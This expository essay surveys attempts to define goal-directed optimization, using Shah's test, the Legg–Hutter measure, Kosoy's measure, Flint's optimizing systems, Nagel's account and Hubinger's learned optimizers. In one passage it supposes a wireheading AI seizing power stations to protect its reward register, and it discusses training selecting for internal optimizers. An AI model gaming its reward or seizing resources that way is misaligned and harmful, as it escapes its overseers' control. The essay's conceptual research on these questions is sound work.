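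If the words are hidden, a program has to do more to start the factory. It could try each of the thousand words in turn, one a minute, and keep repeating the one that works. It would find the right word within 1,000 minutes, or after about 500 on average. This is learning, because the program uses the results of its attempts to change what it does later, but it takes only a few lines of code. The minimax program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe from the rules never learns anything. If Kosoy's requirement depends on learning in the ordinary sense, it therefore excludes the minimax program, even though that program seems to be trying to win, while including the one that just works through a list of words.

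### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter formalized the broad-range idea in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but each environment determines what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

An example from *Universal Intelligence* shows why the range matters. In each round, someone tosses two coins and a player guesses how many will land heads. If the guess is right, the player keeps both coins. For fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, and a program that does this uses no information from the game, just as the "hello" program uses none from its factory. The paper notes that if the coins are biased, a player who keeps count can discover this and change strategy. The table adds a case in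 which the coins land heads 90% of the time.

| Program | Correct guesses, fair coins | Correct guesses, biased coins |
|---|---|---|
| Always guesses one head | 50% | 18% |
| Always guesses two heads | 25% | 81% |
| Counts past results and guesses the commonest | Approaches 50% | Approaches 81% |

Each fixed program can do well with one pair of coins, but only the counting program can do well with both. Legg and Hutter extend this comparison to all computable environments, weighting the simple ones more heavily. For a policy π, the score is

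Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν).

Here V(π, ν) is the policy's expected reward in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with rewards in the distant future counting for little. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 20-bit description therefore has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 30-bit description.

The chair factory contributes almost nothing to this score because describing its robots, wood and warehouse would take a very long program. An environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever it receives "hello" has a short description, so it has more weight, as do similar environments that reward "goodbye" or silence. With a reasonable measure of description length, the "hello" program gets some reward from the environments that favour it but has no great advantage over programs with other fixed outputs, and a policy that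 learns which outputs are rewarded should score much higher.

The measure does not exclude any program outright. Leike and Hutter point out that every policy scores above 0, because one of the computable environments gives a reward of 1 forever whatever the agent does. Every policy also scores below 1, because another environment always gives a reward of 0. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the scale's range, from the simplest reactive agents to the best possible ones, as a strength. Turning the scale into a yes-or-no test would require a threshold. The same paper says that the measure is only theoretical and cannot be applied directly to real agents.

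### Choosing the reference machine

The length of a description depends on the language used to write it, so K(ν) is defined relative to a reference machine, a computer that can run any program. For many purposes, the choice of machine matters little, because changing it alters every description length by at most a fixed number of bits, and a predictor based on these lengths makes only a limited number of extra mistakes.

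Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy and any margin, however small, some weighting of the environments brings the policy's intelligence score within that margin of the highest possible score. They note that this holds even for a policy of doing nothing.

A simple version of their construction works for the "hello" program. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's first output is "hello" and 0 forever otherwise. We can choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short description that it gets 99.9% of the total weight. The "hello" program then scores above 0.999, while a highly capable program that begins with "good morning" scores below 0.001.

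The choice of reference machine can also lower an agent's score. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. If it uses a different one, its score can be close to 0, even though other policies score close to 1.

Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but there is no agreed definition of a natural one. One could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. Short programs like "hello" are also among the easiest to favour under this requirement, because a program that imitates the rigged machine must include a description of the favoured policy, and theirs is short.

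The rewards must also be chosen. In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) points out that the Legg–Hutter measure takes its reward function from outside, and asks whether that function has to be arbitrary. He proposes another measure, intervention complexity, as a standard choice. Rewards matter as much as weights in Shah's test, because chairs get no reward in an environment that rewards only ships.

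### What the program uses from the factory

The "hello" program takes no input from the factory, so it prints the same word whether the warehouse is empty or full. Another possible fix is to require a program to use information about what it is supposed to be steering.

In 2000, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit on how much such information can help. They measured disorder by entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about a system's state, in bits. Their bound is

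ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C).

ΔH(closed) is the reduction in uncertainty a controller achieves in one step when it can sense the system's state. ΔH(open) is the largest reduction any controller could achieve without sensing the state, over all distributions of starting states. I(X; C) is the amount of information the controller's action, C, carries about the state, X.

Suppose chair legs arrive at a machine facing left or right with equal probability, so there is one bit of uncertainty about each. The controller can turn a leg round or leave it alone. A blind controller that does the same thing to every leg removes no uncertainty, because each leg is still equally likely to end up facing either way. A controller with a perfect sensor can make every leg face right, which removes the whole bit. If the sensor is wrong 11% of the time, it provides about half a bit of information about each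 leg. A controller that follows this sensor leaves 11% of the legs facing the wrong way, so it removes about half a bit of uncertainty, the most the bound allows.

The "hello" program's outputs carry no information about the legs, so I(X; C) is zero. But the factory can make every leg face right because its robots have their own sensors. In the bound, these robots count as part of the system that the program acts on. If "hello" makes them straighten twenty legs, a blind controller has removed twenty bits of uncertainty, so ΔH(open) is at least twenty bits.

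So the bound by itself doesn't exclude the "hello" program. It means only that the program can do no better than the best blind controller in the same environment, and in this factory a blind controller can do very well. To exclude the program, we would need an extra rule that a program counts only if reaching the target requires its outputs to depend on the state of its environment. The factory's own control software would count under this rule, because it has to detect which way each leg is facing.

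The rule would also exclude some programs that do difficult work without sensing what they change. A reader of Flint's essay asked about a program that finds the lowest point of a curve by algebra, in one go. It might write the answer into a memory cell without reading the cell first. If the curve never changes, the program's output depends on nothing in its surroundings, although the calculation may be long. The reader thought this was plainly a kind of optimization.

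A program that uses information may still do little of the steering. Suppose the factory displays a new start word every minute, chosen at random from 1,024 words, and stops if it receives the wrong one. The copying program then uses ten bits of information a minute, while a program that always prints "hello" would nearly always leave the factory idle. But the copying program still contains no information about chairs, and the robots do all the building.

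### A penalty for complicated goals and beliefs

The chair factory and the environments in the proofs are both suspicious because someone has built the hard part of the task into them. Kosoy's formal measure of "goal-directed intelligence" is meant to prevent this by penalizing complicated goals and beliefs.

The measure considers a policy π, a goal U that assigns a value to each possible history, and a prior ζ, which describes the environments the policy might face and how likely they are. Simply requiring π to be optimal for some U and ζ excludes nothing, because U could reward only what π does, or ζ could assume that any other behaviour leads to disaster. Kosoy instead says that π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some U and ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

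C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

C measures complexity by combining a program's length with the time and memory it needs, including for the work it does before it starts receiving inputs. Time enters as a logarithm, so searching through 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities adds about as much to C as storing 100 bits. D(ζ₀‖ζ), a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, shows how far ζ departs from a default prior ζ₀ that favours simple environments. It is very large for a prior that is certain of disaster after any unusual action.

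For example, suppose it takes 2,000 units to specify a game and a reasonable prior over opponents. If every policy that plays as well as a certain program takes at least 2,300 units to specify, the program scores at least 300. Padding the code with useless lines doesn't raise the score, because the score is based on the simplest policy that plays equally well.

The "hello" program scores poorly on this measure. The program does as well as itself, so g can't exceed the program's complexity minus the complexity of the goal and prior. Suppose the program has a complexity of 50 units and describing a warehouse full of chairs takes 5,000. The score for that goal is then at most −4,950. A goal of printing "hello" every minute is much simpler, but it is still about as complex as the program, so the score is close to zero. The copying program has the same problem.

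One reader objected that we can turn any policy into a goal by adding a small piece of code that gives a reward only if every output so far matches what the policy would produce. The policy would then never be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy replied that this is why such contrived goals give a score of about zero, while an intelligent policy has some other goal that is much simpler than any policy that achieves it equally well.

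Kosoy also suggested using only goals that concern the state of the environment, not the program's own behaviour. This would exclude the wrapper, but not the "hello" program in the chair factory, because a full warehouse is a state of the environment. The penalty for complexity does exclude that program. Requiring only that the program be simple would admit it. When another proposal treated low complexity as a mark of goal-directed policies, Shah pointed out that a policy that always takes the same action is extremely simple but not goal-directed.

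Kosoy's measure has an advantage over Legg and Hutter's. Kosoy argues that, in a version of the measure that counts only description length, changing the reference machine shifts scores by at most a constant. The same change can move a Legg–Hutter score almost from one end of the scale to the other. Kosoy also conjectures that a policy picked at random is unlikely to score highly. If so, high scores would be rare, even though every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for something.

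The drawback is that short programs can't score highly, even if they optimize well. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, a little under 2¹⁸, so if each doubling of running time counts as one unit, searching them all adds only about 18 units to the total for a program that already contains the rules. The minimax program therefore scores little more than the units its search adds. A program that plays the same moves from a table gets the same score, because the measure applies to policies, not code. A comment on *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, an overview of research on mathematical theories of agents, makes a similar point about another measure, ADAM. It suggests, without claiming to prove it, that some very agentic programs may score low because explicit optimization algorithms are simple.

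A low threshold would not reliably separate the minimax program from "hello" either. A gap of 18 units may be smaller than the constant that depends on the reference machine, and if only description length counts, the time the search takes does not count.

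## What makes a target state a goal rather than just where things end up?

Kosoy's measure penalizes complicated goals, so a program can't get a high score just because someone tailored a goal to what it already does. Shah required only that the target be "interesting" and didn't define the word.

"Interesting" can't just mean that the target set is small. Shah doesn't count one exact arrangement of a room's air molecules as interesting, even though it is a far smaller target than his chair, which can stand anywhere and have any number of legs. He still needs the word, because many things settle into a final condition without anyone having a goal, and a program can set off many of these changes.

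### Things that settle

If someone heats one end of a metal bar and then wraps the bar in insulation, the heat spreads until the temperature is nearly uniform. If someone then heats the middle with a torch, the bar evens out again. A reader of Flint's essay pointed out that the bar fits his definition of an optimizing system. The target set contains the states of uniform temperature, and the basin contains every distribution of heat that doesn't vaporize the bar. The reader added that the bar seems more robust than an AI, since it still conducts heat after losing a small piece, while a similar loss might disable the AI's computer.

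Another reader, crediting the example to Ramana Kumar, asked about a galaxy with a big black hole in the middle, which tends towards having an even bigger one. Flint accepted that this is an optimizing system, and said the same of a large planet that smaller planets eventually fall into. He noted that a black hole doesn't respond meaningfully to hurdles, and conceded that his definition "isn't yet a very good definition of what agency is". He said he liked Shah's comment as a way of approaching agency.

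Even Flint's examples of systems that don't optimize can count as optimizing systems if the target is different. A third reader observed that a satellite gradually loses speed to the thin air in its orbit, so it tends to end up as junk on the Earth's surface. A nudge usually changes only when and where it lands. If the satellite has thrusters that keep it in a chosen orbit, it is an optimizing system for that orbit, and the drag is a perturbation. If the target is instead junk on the surface, the drag is part of the system and the thrusters are the perturbation. Moving one of Flint's billiard balls changes the arrangement in which they come to rest, but if a state includes the balls' speeds, "every ball at rest" is a small target set that they always reach.

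None of these systems needs a program, so Shah's comparison of the environment with and without one excludes them. But suppose a bakery's ovens stay hot unless a program cuts the power, and the program cuts the power again whenever someone restores it. Everything in the bakery then cools to room temperature, however hot the ovens were. The program has turned the bakery into an optimizing system, so the program passes Shah's test for this target unless the word "interesting" rules it out.

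### The bottle cap

Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* uses a similar case against definitions of optimization based on how much worse an outcome would be without the object, which he also tested on his liver. Water tends to evaporate or spill from an open bottle but stays in a closed one, so the cap appears to optimize for keeping the water in. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object designed by someone who wanted the water to stay there. He credits the example to Abram Demski.

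Filan didn't find the example very compelling, because Yudkowsky's definition can exclude the cap on the grounds that "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of it than "an optimizer". But this reply made him uneasy, because some systems fall short of the best result in complicated ways that anyone could predict from their source code, and he thought these should still count as optimizers.

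A comment beneath Filan's post compares an ordinary bottle cap with a superintelligent one that has manufacturing arms and is dedicated to staying on. Both keep the water in, but the ordinary cap does so in far fewer circumstances and can do little to stop a person who wants to remove it. Flint calls this difference robustness.

Flint answers the original example more directly in *The ground of optimization*. The basin and the target set for the capped bottle are both the set of states with all the water inside, so the water doesn't move from a larger set to a smaller one. If someone puts a water molecule outside the bottle, the cap doesn't bring it back.

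The reader who discussed the satellite objected that Flint had chosen this basin himself. She imagined a sealed room containing a bottle whose cap lets water molecules in but not out, so any molecules outside would eventually hit the cap and end up inside. If the basin includes states with water outside the bottle, this is an optimizing system. With Flint's narrower basin it is not, even though the cap works the same way. She suggested starting with a basin larger than the target set and judging the system by how it behaves from there. By that test, the bottle with the one-way cap is an optimizing system, but a bottle with an ordinary cap is not, because water outside it stays outside.

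A one-way cap would need a source of energy, or it would break the second law of thermodynamics. But a container can do something similar by evaporating water poured anywhere into it and condensing the water in one place. Flint accepted that such a container would be an optimizing system, and compared it to a ball rolling downhill because it has nothing like agency.

So Flint can explain why an ordinary cap isn't an optimizing system for keeping water in the bottle. But the reader who described the metal bar noticed that a cap also springs back into shape after a slight squeeze. It is therefore an optimizing system for being cap-shaped.

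### Counting states

Perhaps a goal is a target that the system would be very unlikely to reach by chance. In a reply to a reader, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target set relative to the basin. If |B| is the number of states in the basin and |T| the number in the target set, one way to express this in bits is

log₂(|B| / |T|).

The ordinary capped bottle scores 0 because its basin and target set are the same. Given a tray of ten coins, a machine that turns over any coin showing tails takes all 1,024 possible arrangements to a single one, all heads, so it scores 10.

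Yudkowsky's measure of improbability is also in bits. If a state at least as good as the actual outcome would arise by itself with probability p, the score is log₂(1/p). The two measures agree for the coin machine and an agent who likes heads. But if the agent throws the coins once and happens to get ten heads, that result also scores 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. The throw doesn't count under Flint's definition because the next one will probably come out differently.

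The measures also treat near misses differently. If one coin is stuck on tails, the machine never gets all ten heads, so it fails for that target. But only 11 of the 1,024 arrangements have at least nine heads, so Yudkowsky's measure still gives nine heads about 6.5 bits. Kosoy drew the same contrast in her review of Flint's essay, noting that improbability comes in degrees, while a system either reaches a target set or doesn't.

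Neither kind of counting measures skill. A reader described a program that only sets a variable to 0, over and over. An 8-bit variable can hold 256 values, and the program takes all of them to one, which scores 8 bits. With a 64-bit variable, the same line of code scores 64 bits. The square-root program does much more computation but scores lower than that. Its main basin runs from 0 to about 15.87, so it scores about 24 bits if the target is an interval one millionth wide around √2.

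The same reader noted that anyone can raise a system's score by adding irrelevant variables to its description and assuming they return to 0 after every step. One remedy is to choose the simplest adequate description, but two observers might still disagree about which is simplest. The reader also suggested looking at how many other optimizing systems share the same target. The zeroing program would then get less credit, because many programs can set a variable to 0.

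### Large and small versions of the same target

The score also depends on what counts as a state. Suppose a box contains 100 gas molecules, and the target is to have between 40 and 60 of them in the left half. If we record only the number on the left, there are 101 possible states, and about 21% of them are in the target set. If we record which half each molecule is in, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and about 96% of them are in the target set.

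| What counts as a state | Share of states in the target set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The number of molecules on the left | 21 in 101 | 2.27 bits |
| Which half each molecule is in | About 96 in 100 | 0.05 bits |

With a million molecules and a target of 49.5% to 50.5% of them on the left, the first observer's score rises to about 6.6 bits and the second's falls to almost zero.

Flint uses the second observer's way of counting when he considers the whole universe, which tends towards a uniform haze. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is already close to that haze, so the target set contains nearly the whole basin, and Flint concludes that the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system. The reader who described the metal bar preferred the first observer's way, because people usually care about large-scale conditions such as temperature. Counted that way, the target is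 tiny, and the universe is a very powerful optimizer that takes almost forever to finish.

Counting every physical detail would exclude far more than the universe. In classical physics, two different exact states of a closed system never turn into the same state, so a thousand starting states are still a thousand different states an hour later and can't all fit into a set of ten. Even a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley wherever it starts leaves different final states, because friction warms the ground slightly differently from each starting point. One reader made a related objection from entropy. A mushroom growing in a sealed box seems to be as good an optimizing system as Flint's tree, yet there are more ways to arrange the atoms into the grown mushroom and its surroundings than into the original spores and soil.

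So to apply Flint's definition, someone has to decide which details to ignore. For a program this is often easy, because engineers treat a memory cell as holding a 0 or a 1 and ignore the heat it gives off. It is harder when the target is a tidy room or a well-run company.

### A destination or a direction

A goal may have no final state. The reader who asked about the black hole also imagined someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. Whatever speed she reaches, she tries to go faster, so no set of states is her target. The reader proposed replacing the target set with a utility function, which gives every state a score, and defining an optimizing system as one whose score tends to rise. Flint had run into the same problem with his example of a person trying to make money, because a bank balance has no upper limit.

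Flint worried that for every system, there is some ranking of states that fits it. *Defining optimization* describes a similar difficulty, that someone can always say a system was optimizing for the exact outcome it produced. If a car rusts in a field, we can rank each of its states above the one before, and the car climbs that ranking every day. Even the billiard balls climb a ranking that places slower balls above faster ones.

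It is a slight exaggeration to say that every system climbs some ranking of its states. A reader described a universe that contains only a box with a rock in it, where nothing happens, even after someone moves the rock out of the box. Flint agreed that the only ranking that fits gives every state the same score, and that this should count as no optimization, just like a target set that contains every state. A clock can't keep climbing a ranking either, because its hands return to the same position, and so to the same rank, every twelve hours. But any system that keeps changing without returning to an earlier state does climb some ranking.

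Flint considered requiring that the ranking have a short description, but called this "quite dicey". The ranking "more disorder is better" has a very short description, and it fits the whole universe. He therefore wanted a measure that would score such a ranking close to zero, because it ranks nearly all possible states almost equally high. He didn't have one that would also work for the traveller, whose ranking has no highest state to compare with the rest.

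Flint cared most about systems that recover from disturbances, and a series of target sets might keep that idea without requiring a final state. Suppose the traveller starts from rest and her speed rises by 10 km/h every hour, so she reaches 100 km/h after ten hours and 200 km/h after twenty. If a storm cuts her speed by 50 km/h, she passes each later mark five hours late. She still reaches the target sets "at least 100 km/h" and "at least 200 km/h". A growing black hole also passes one mark after another, so a series of target sets helps with goals that have no end but doesn't separate goals from mere tendencies.

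### Purpose in 1943

Philosophers and engineers faced the same problem long before AI became a concern. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow wanted to show that science could use the concept of purpose. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

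Like Shah, Rosenblueth and colleagues ignore what is inside the object. They look only at its output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and how this relates to its input (any outside event that changes the object). They call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. A torpedo that homes in on ships is purposeful in this sense. A clock is not, even though people build clocks for a purpose, because its hands don't move towards any final condition. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a very similar idea in 1917.

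In 1950 another philosopher, Richard Taylor, objected that this definition excluded hardly anything. A stone that falls off a roof and comes to rest against a dustbin has also reached a definite relation to another object. Taylor thought that purpose depends on an agent's wants and beliefs, which an observer can't find in the movements alone. Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that scientists must recognize purpose from behaviour, not from speculation about what is inside the object. If a machine behaves in the way that leads people to call an animal purposeful, they argued, the same word should apply to the machine. Taylor answered that people don't need to watch their own behaviour to know their purposes.

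The argument resembles the one about "interesting". Rosenblueth and his colleagues needed a way to exclude the stone, and by writing "may interpret" they left the decision to the observer.

### Missing goals and too many goals

Israel Scheffler, another philosopher, later raised two problems for accounts of this kind. The first is that people and animals often pursue things that don't exist, so purposeful behaviour can't always consist in reaching a relation to a real object. A program can do this too, for example by trying every fraction in turn to find one whose square is exactly 2. Anyone who reads the code can see what the program is looking for, but no such fraction exists, so it will run forever. Flint's definition can't describe this search as a tendency towards finding the fraction, because there is no possible state in which the program has found it.

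The other problem is that a system that reaches its goal also reaches many other states. When a torpedo hits a ship, it also hits the ship's paint and arrives above a particular patch of seabed. The thermostat program that keeps a room near 20 degrees also keeps the butter on the table soft and the thermometer's reading near 20.

Perturbing the system can rule out some of these candidates. If someone puts the butter in the fridge, the program keeps the room just as warm, so soft butter was not the target. If someone then puts a lamp beside the thermometer, so that it reads 3 degrees too high, the program switches the heater off when the room reaches 17 degrees. The room now stays between 15.8 and 18.8 degrees, while the reading stays between 18.8 and 21.8, close to its old range. This suggests that the program steers the reading, and steers the room's temperature only while the thermometer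 is accurate.

But perturbing a system can't show which of two conditions is its goal if they always occur together. At a fixed pressure and humidity, warmer air is less dense, so nobody could tell from the program's behaviour whether it was controlling the air's temperature or density. An observer who calls temperature the goal does so because people care about temperature, which is not a fact about the program.

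### The ball in the bowl

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, tried to distinguish goals from states where a system merely ends up, without mentioning minds. On his account, a goal-directed system stays at or keeps moving toward its target state because a change in one variable compensates for a change in another. For example, if a person gets too hot, sweating offsets the rise in temperature. Nagel added that the variables must be independent, meaning that apart from the system's own control mechanism, any value of one could occur with any value of the other.

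This excludes a ball in a bowl. If someone pushes the ball up the side, gravity pulls it back, but the ball's position fixes the strength of that pull, so the ball can't be halfway up the side without being pulled towards the bottom. In a room with a thermostat, by contrast, the heater could physically be off while the room is cold. It turns on in the cold only because a program connects it to the temperature.

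Nagel's condition therefore excludes many of the uninteresting physical cases, including the metal bar, where the difference in temperature determines the flow of heat. Programs are harder to judge. The table applies the condition to some of the earlier examples. Its answers are inferences that Nagel did not make.

| System | What changes | What compensates | Are the two independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
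| Ball in a bowl | Position | Pull towards the bottom | No |
| Metal bar | Difference in temperature | Flow of heat | No |
| Thermostat program | Room temperature | Heater signal | Yes |
| Square-root program, as a formula | Estimate | Slope | No |
| Square-root program, as memory cells | Stored estimate | Stored slope | Yes |
| Program that writes 0 | Variable | Nothing varies | Does not apply |

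Whether the square-root program satisfies Nagel's condition depends on whether we study the formula or the physical computer. In the formula, the estimate determines the slope, just as the ball's position determines the pull, so the program fails the condition. In the computer's memory, the estimate and the slope are separate numbers, and someone with a debugger can change the slope without changing the estimate. Flint insists on studying the physical computer, and if he is right, the program satisfies the condition.

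A trivial change can also give the zeroing program a compensating variable. Instead of writing 0, it could copy the variable into a second cell, then subtract the copy from the original. The amount it subtracts now depends on how far the variable is from 0, and the two cells could hold any pair of numbers before the program acts. The result is the same, but the new version passes Nagel's condition. So the condition can distinguish a thermostat from a metal bar, but meeting it doesn't establish that a program's target is worth calling a goal.

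The hello program from the chair factory fails Nagel's condition because it prints the same word whatever happens to the chairs. The factory's robots meet the condition because they build more chairs when some are missing. Nagel's condition is more useful here than the size of the target because we can use it to find the part whose changes make up for the damage.

### Eaters and gliders

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to make Flint's terms exact using Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce patterns that resemble some of Flint's examples. A block, a square of four live cells, stays as it is, like a bottle cap. A glider travels diagonally and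 doesn't return to its old path after a disturbance, like a satellite. An eater destroys gliders that reach it in the right way and then recovers its own shape, so Krakovna and Kumar compare it to a ball in a valley.

The Game of Life has no built-in boundary between an agent and its environment, since both are made of cells. Krakovna and Kumar therefore represent the agent as a finite pattern, p, and each possible environment as a board, c, with a hole for the pattern. Putting p into the hole gives the starting board c(p). They call a set of boards a property. A pattern p is robust for a property P within a set of environments C if, for every c in C, the board c(p) eventually becomes a board in P.

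They then define the basin as the largest set of environments within which the pattern is robust for P. This answers the objection to Flint's bottle cap, because nobody can shrink the basin to get a different answer. They also do the reverse, holding the environments fixed and looking for the smallest property that the pattern always reaches.

Suppose an eater is placed in eight environments, each with one glider approaching it along the same path from a different distance. All eight boards end with the eater alone, so the smallest property contains one board. Now suppose a block is placed in eight environments, each with a different unchanging pattern elsewhere on the board. Nothing changes, so the smallest property contains eight boards. On the log₂ measure, the eater scores 3 bits and the block scores 0.

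Reaching a property is also different from keeping it. A program that counts repeatedly from 0 to 255 reaches 137 once every 256 steps, whatever number someone sets it to, but never stays there. Krakovna and Kumar define robustness by whether the board reaches the property, and note that requiring the board to keep it from some point on would be stricter. The two definitions are equivalent if boards with property P only ever turn into other boards with P.

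Krakovna and Kumar found no clearly correct way to measure the size of a property, and they leave the question open. One could count the boards that have it or the live cells on those boards, measure the area those cells cover, or use the length of the shortest program that describes the property.

They also had to correct an early claim that the empty board is an optimizing system because stray cells that can't survive soon disappear from it. A single live cell added far from a block also disappears. It dies at the next step because it has no neighbours, and only the block remains. The same is true of every finite pattern, so by this criterion all of them are optimizing systems, "which is not very interesting".

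Shah's comparison is one way to avoid this problem, because the stray cell would die just as quickly without the block. Another, suggested by a reader, is to treat two parts of the board as separate systems if neither can affect the other before each reaches its target. For example, if two planets are about to collide twenty light years away, the universe as a whole tends towards their collision, but nobody on Earth deserves credit for it.

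Krakovna and Kumar also call a pattern retargetable for a set of possible goals if, for each goal, a small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal within the same set of environments. For example, a glider gun keeps producing gliders, and rotating it can send one into any quarter of the board. By contrast, no small change to a metal bar would make it settle with one end hot. Retargetability is closer to the ordinary idea of a goal than size is, because it separates the ability to reach a target from the choice of target.

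But retargetability may reduce robustness. Changing the input to a pattern that works as a computer can give it a new target, so any environment that changes the input also takes the pattern away from its old target. A thermostat has the same weakness, because a child can change the temperature with the same dial its owner uses to set it.

### Interesting to whom?

Two targets can match on all these measures and still differ in how interesting they seem. Suppose one program puts the numbers 1 to 8 into ascending order, and another puts them into the order 8, 5, 4, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2. There are 40,320 ways to arrange eight numbers, so each program scores 15.3 bits. If both use the same method of swapping neighbours, they are also equally robust. The second order is alphabetical by the numbers' English names, but it looks arbitrary until someone points this out.

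A reader of Flint's essay argued that whether an observer judges a system to be optimizing depends mostly on whether its target looks like a natural class to that observer. What looks natural depends on what the observer has seen before. The reader added that this can reinforce itself. People familiar with chairs build factories that make more of them, and the next generation grows up surrounded by chairs and finds "chair" an even more obvious category.

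This would make agency partly relative to an observer's frame of reference. Once observers agree on the states and perturbations, Flint's definition settles whether the second program produces alphabetical order from every starting order, but they can still disagree about whether alphabetical order is interesting. Shah's word adds a judgement about which of the resulting targets matter.

That judgement could be dangerous if people applied it to whatever an AI is doing. A wireheading AI's target is a high number in a register, which most people would find dull, but the AI would still be dangerous if it took over power stations to protect the register. However, Shah's definition requires only one interesting task, so an AI capable of taking over power stations would almost certainly meet it through something else it could do.

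## Does it matter how the program works inside?

Shah's definition puts any two programs that behave identically in the same category, even if one plans its moves and the other reads them from a list. Other researchers think only the planner is pursuing a goal, so they prefer to classify programs by their internal computation.

### Programs that search

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave this view its best-known form in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. The minimax program for tic-tac-toe qualifies because it goes through the possible continuations and scores each by who wins. A thermostat program doesn't qualify because it compares one reading with one number, without searching through alternatives.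 A bottle cap doesn't search either, so this definition can exclude it without any argument about basins.

Hubinger and colleagues worried about what training might produce. According to *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, they argued that if training favours simple models, it will tend to select ones that optimize, because a short search procedure can replace a very long list of responses.

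Finding the objective inside a program can be hard. An inspector looking for an explicit objective in Flint's square-root program would find a variable named "objective" that the program never uses. The program finds √2 because of the line that calculates the slope, where the objective is only implicit.

Shah doubted that search was the right criterion even before he wrote his own definition. He expected most agents that search for the best action to be goal-directed, but gave the exception of an agent that searches for actions beginning with the letter A. He also thought search wasn't necessary, since many humans are goal-directed without using a goal built into their brains to choose actions. In a comment on Flint's essay, he wrote that he disliked the 2019 definition. When he spoke of such systems, he usually meant only that running a trained model performs a computation that does "reasoning".

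A reader of Flint's essay proposed defining optimization by planning instead of outcomes. Under this definition, Alice would be optimizing for more paintings when she presses her button, because that is what she is planning for, even though the outcome is fewer. But the definition requires deciding which computations are plans, which is about as hard as deciding which programs have goals.

The computation alone doesn't determine whether a program is goal-directed, either. In a related discussion, a commenter imagined a website where people enter their thermostat's state and read whether the heater should be on. The site does the same computation as the thermostat, but it doesn't seem like an agent because nothing connects it to the room. It would still pass Shah's test in a house where somebody reads the screen and works the switch, just as the chess engine does with its helper.

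### A table in place of a planner

Shah's tic-tac-toe table lost as soon as the rules changed, while the minimax program adapted, because the table was too short to include moves for the new rules. The game has 5,478 possible positions, so a second table of at most that size can hold the right moves for the version in which three in a row loses. A program that has both tables, and is told which rules apply, handles the change exactly as minimax does.

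A giant lookup table, with an entry for every possible history of inputs, is the extreme case. Such tables soon become too large to build as the histories get longer. If a program receives one of ten possible inputs at each of twenty steps, its table needs about 1.1 × 10²⁰ entries, which would fill more than 100 million terabytes at one byte each.

If someone could build a lookup table that copied a planner, it would pass Shah's test wherever the planner does. It would not be an optimizer by the 2019 definition, because it looks up one entry without comparing it with others. This difference would hardly matter to anyone in its way. It does matter for a table that someone could actually build, because such a table has gaps. The table and the planner can agree on every test that people have tried and then differ on the first input that the table doesn't cover. Knowing that the planner searches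 gives us a reason to expect it to keep acting sensibly on such inputs.

### A camera that follows a face

Flint excludes the face-recognition network because it works in a single pass. The network also doesn't search for anything, so he and Hubinger agree on this case.

Suppose, though, that the network reports how far a face is from the centre of the picture, and that ten times a second a motor turns the camera by half the reported angle. A face that starts 20 degrees off-centre is 10 degrees off after one turn, 5 after two and less than 1 after five. If the person walks across the room, the camera follows her. The network, camera and motor now form an optimizing system for keeping her in view, so the network passes Shah's test. The network's internal workings haven't changed, and each pass is still one calculation with no memory of the last. The motor and camera provide the repetition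 that Flint's definition requires.

### A minimum found by algebra

The algebraic solver is a harder case for Flint, because people ordinarily call what it does optimization. For example, the curve x² − 6x + 11 has a slope of 2x − 6, which is zero at the lowest point, so a program can find that point, x = 3, by dividing 6 by 2. It doesn't start with an estimate and correct it. The reader who raised the case asked for a reason not to call this program an optimizer.

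Flint replied that one-shot methods are rarer in practice than they seem. The quadratic formula requires a square root, which computers typically find by repeated approximation, and engineers often prefer iterative methods for large systems of equations because they are more stable. He conceded that one-shot methods exist and that his use of "optimization" therefore differs from the common one. But he is interested in whether a method corrects errors. If someone flips a bit midway through a one-shot calculation, the error stays and may grow, whereas an iterative method drives it back towards zero. In the example, changing the stored 6 to an 8 just before the division makes the program report 4, and no later step corrects the error.

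The reader replied that an optimization problem doesn't involve time. "Find the x at which this curve is lowest" includes no starting state or sequence of states, so it would be surprising if the concept needed them. The reader also pointed out that the iterative step inside a one-shot method usually solves a smaller problem than the original. For example, computing a square root means finding a number with a given square, whatever the larger problem was. If an AI worked this way, giving each of its parts the right objective might not give the whole AI the right objective.

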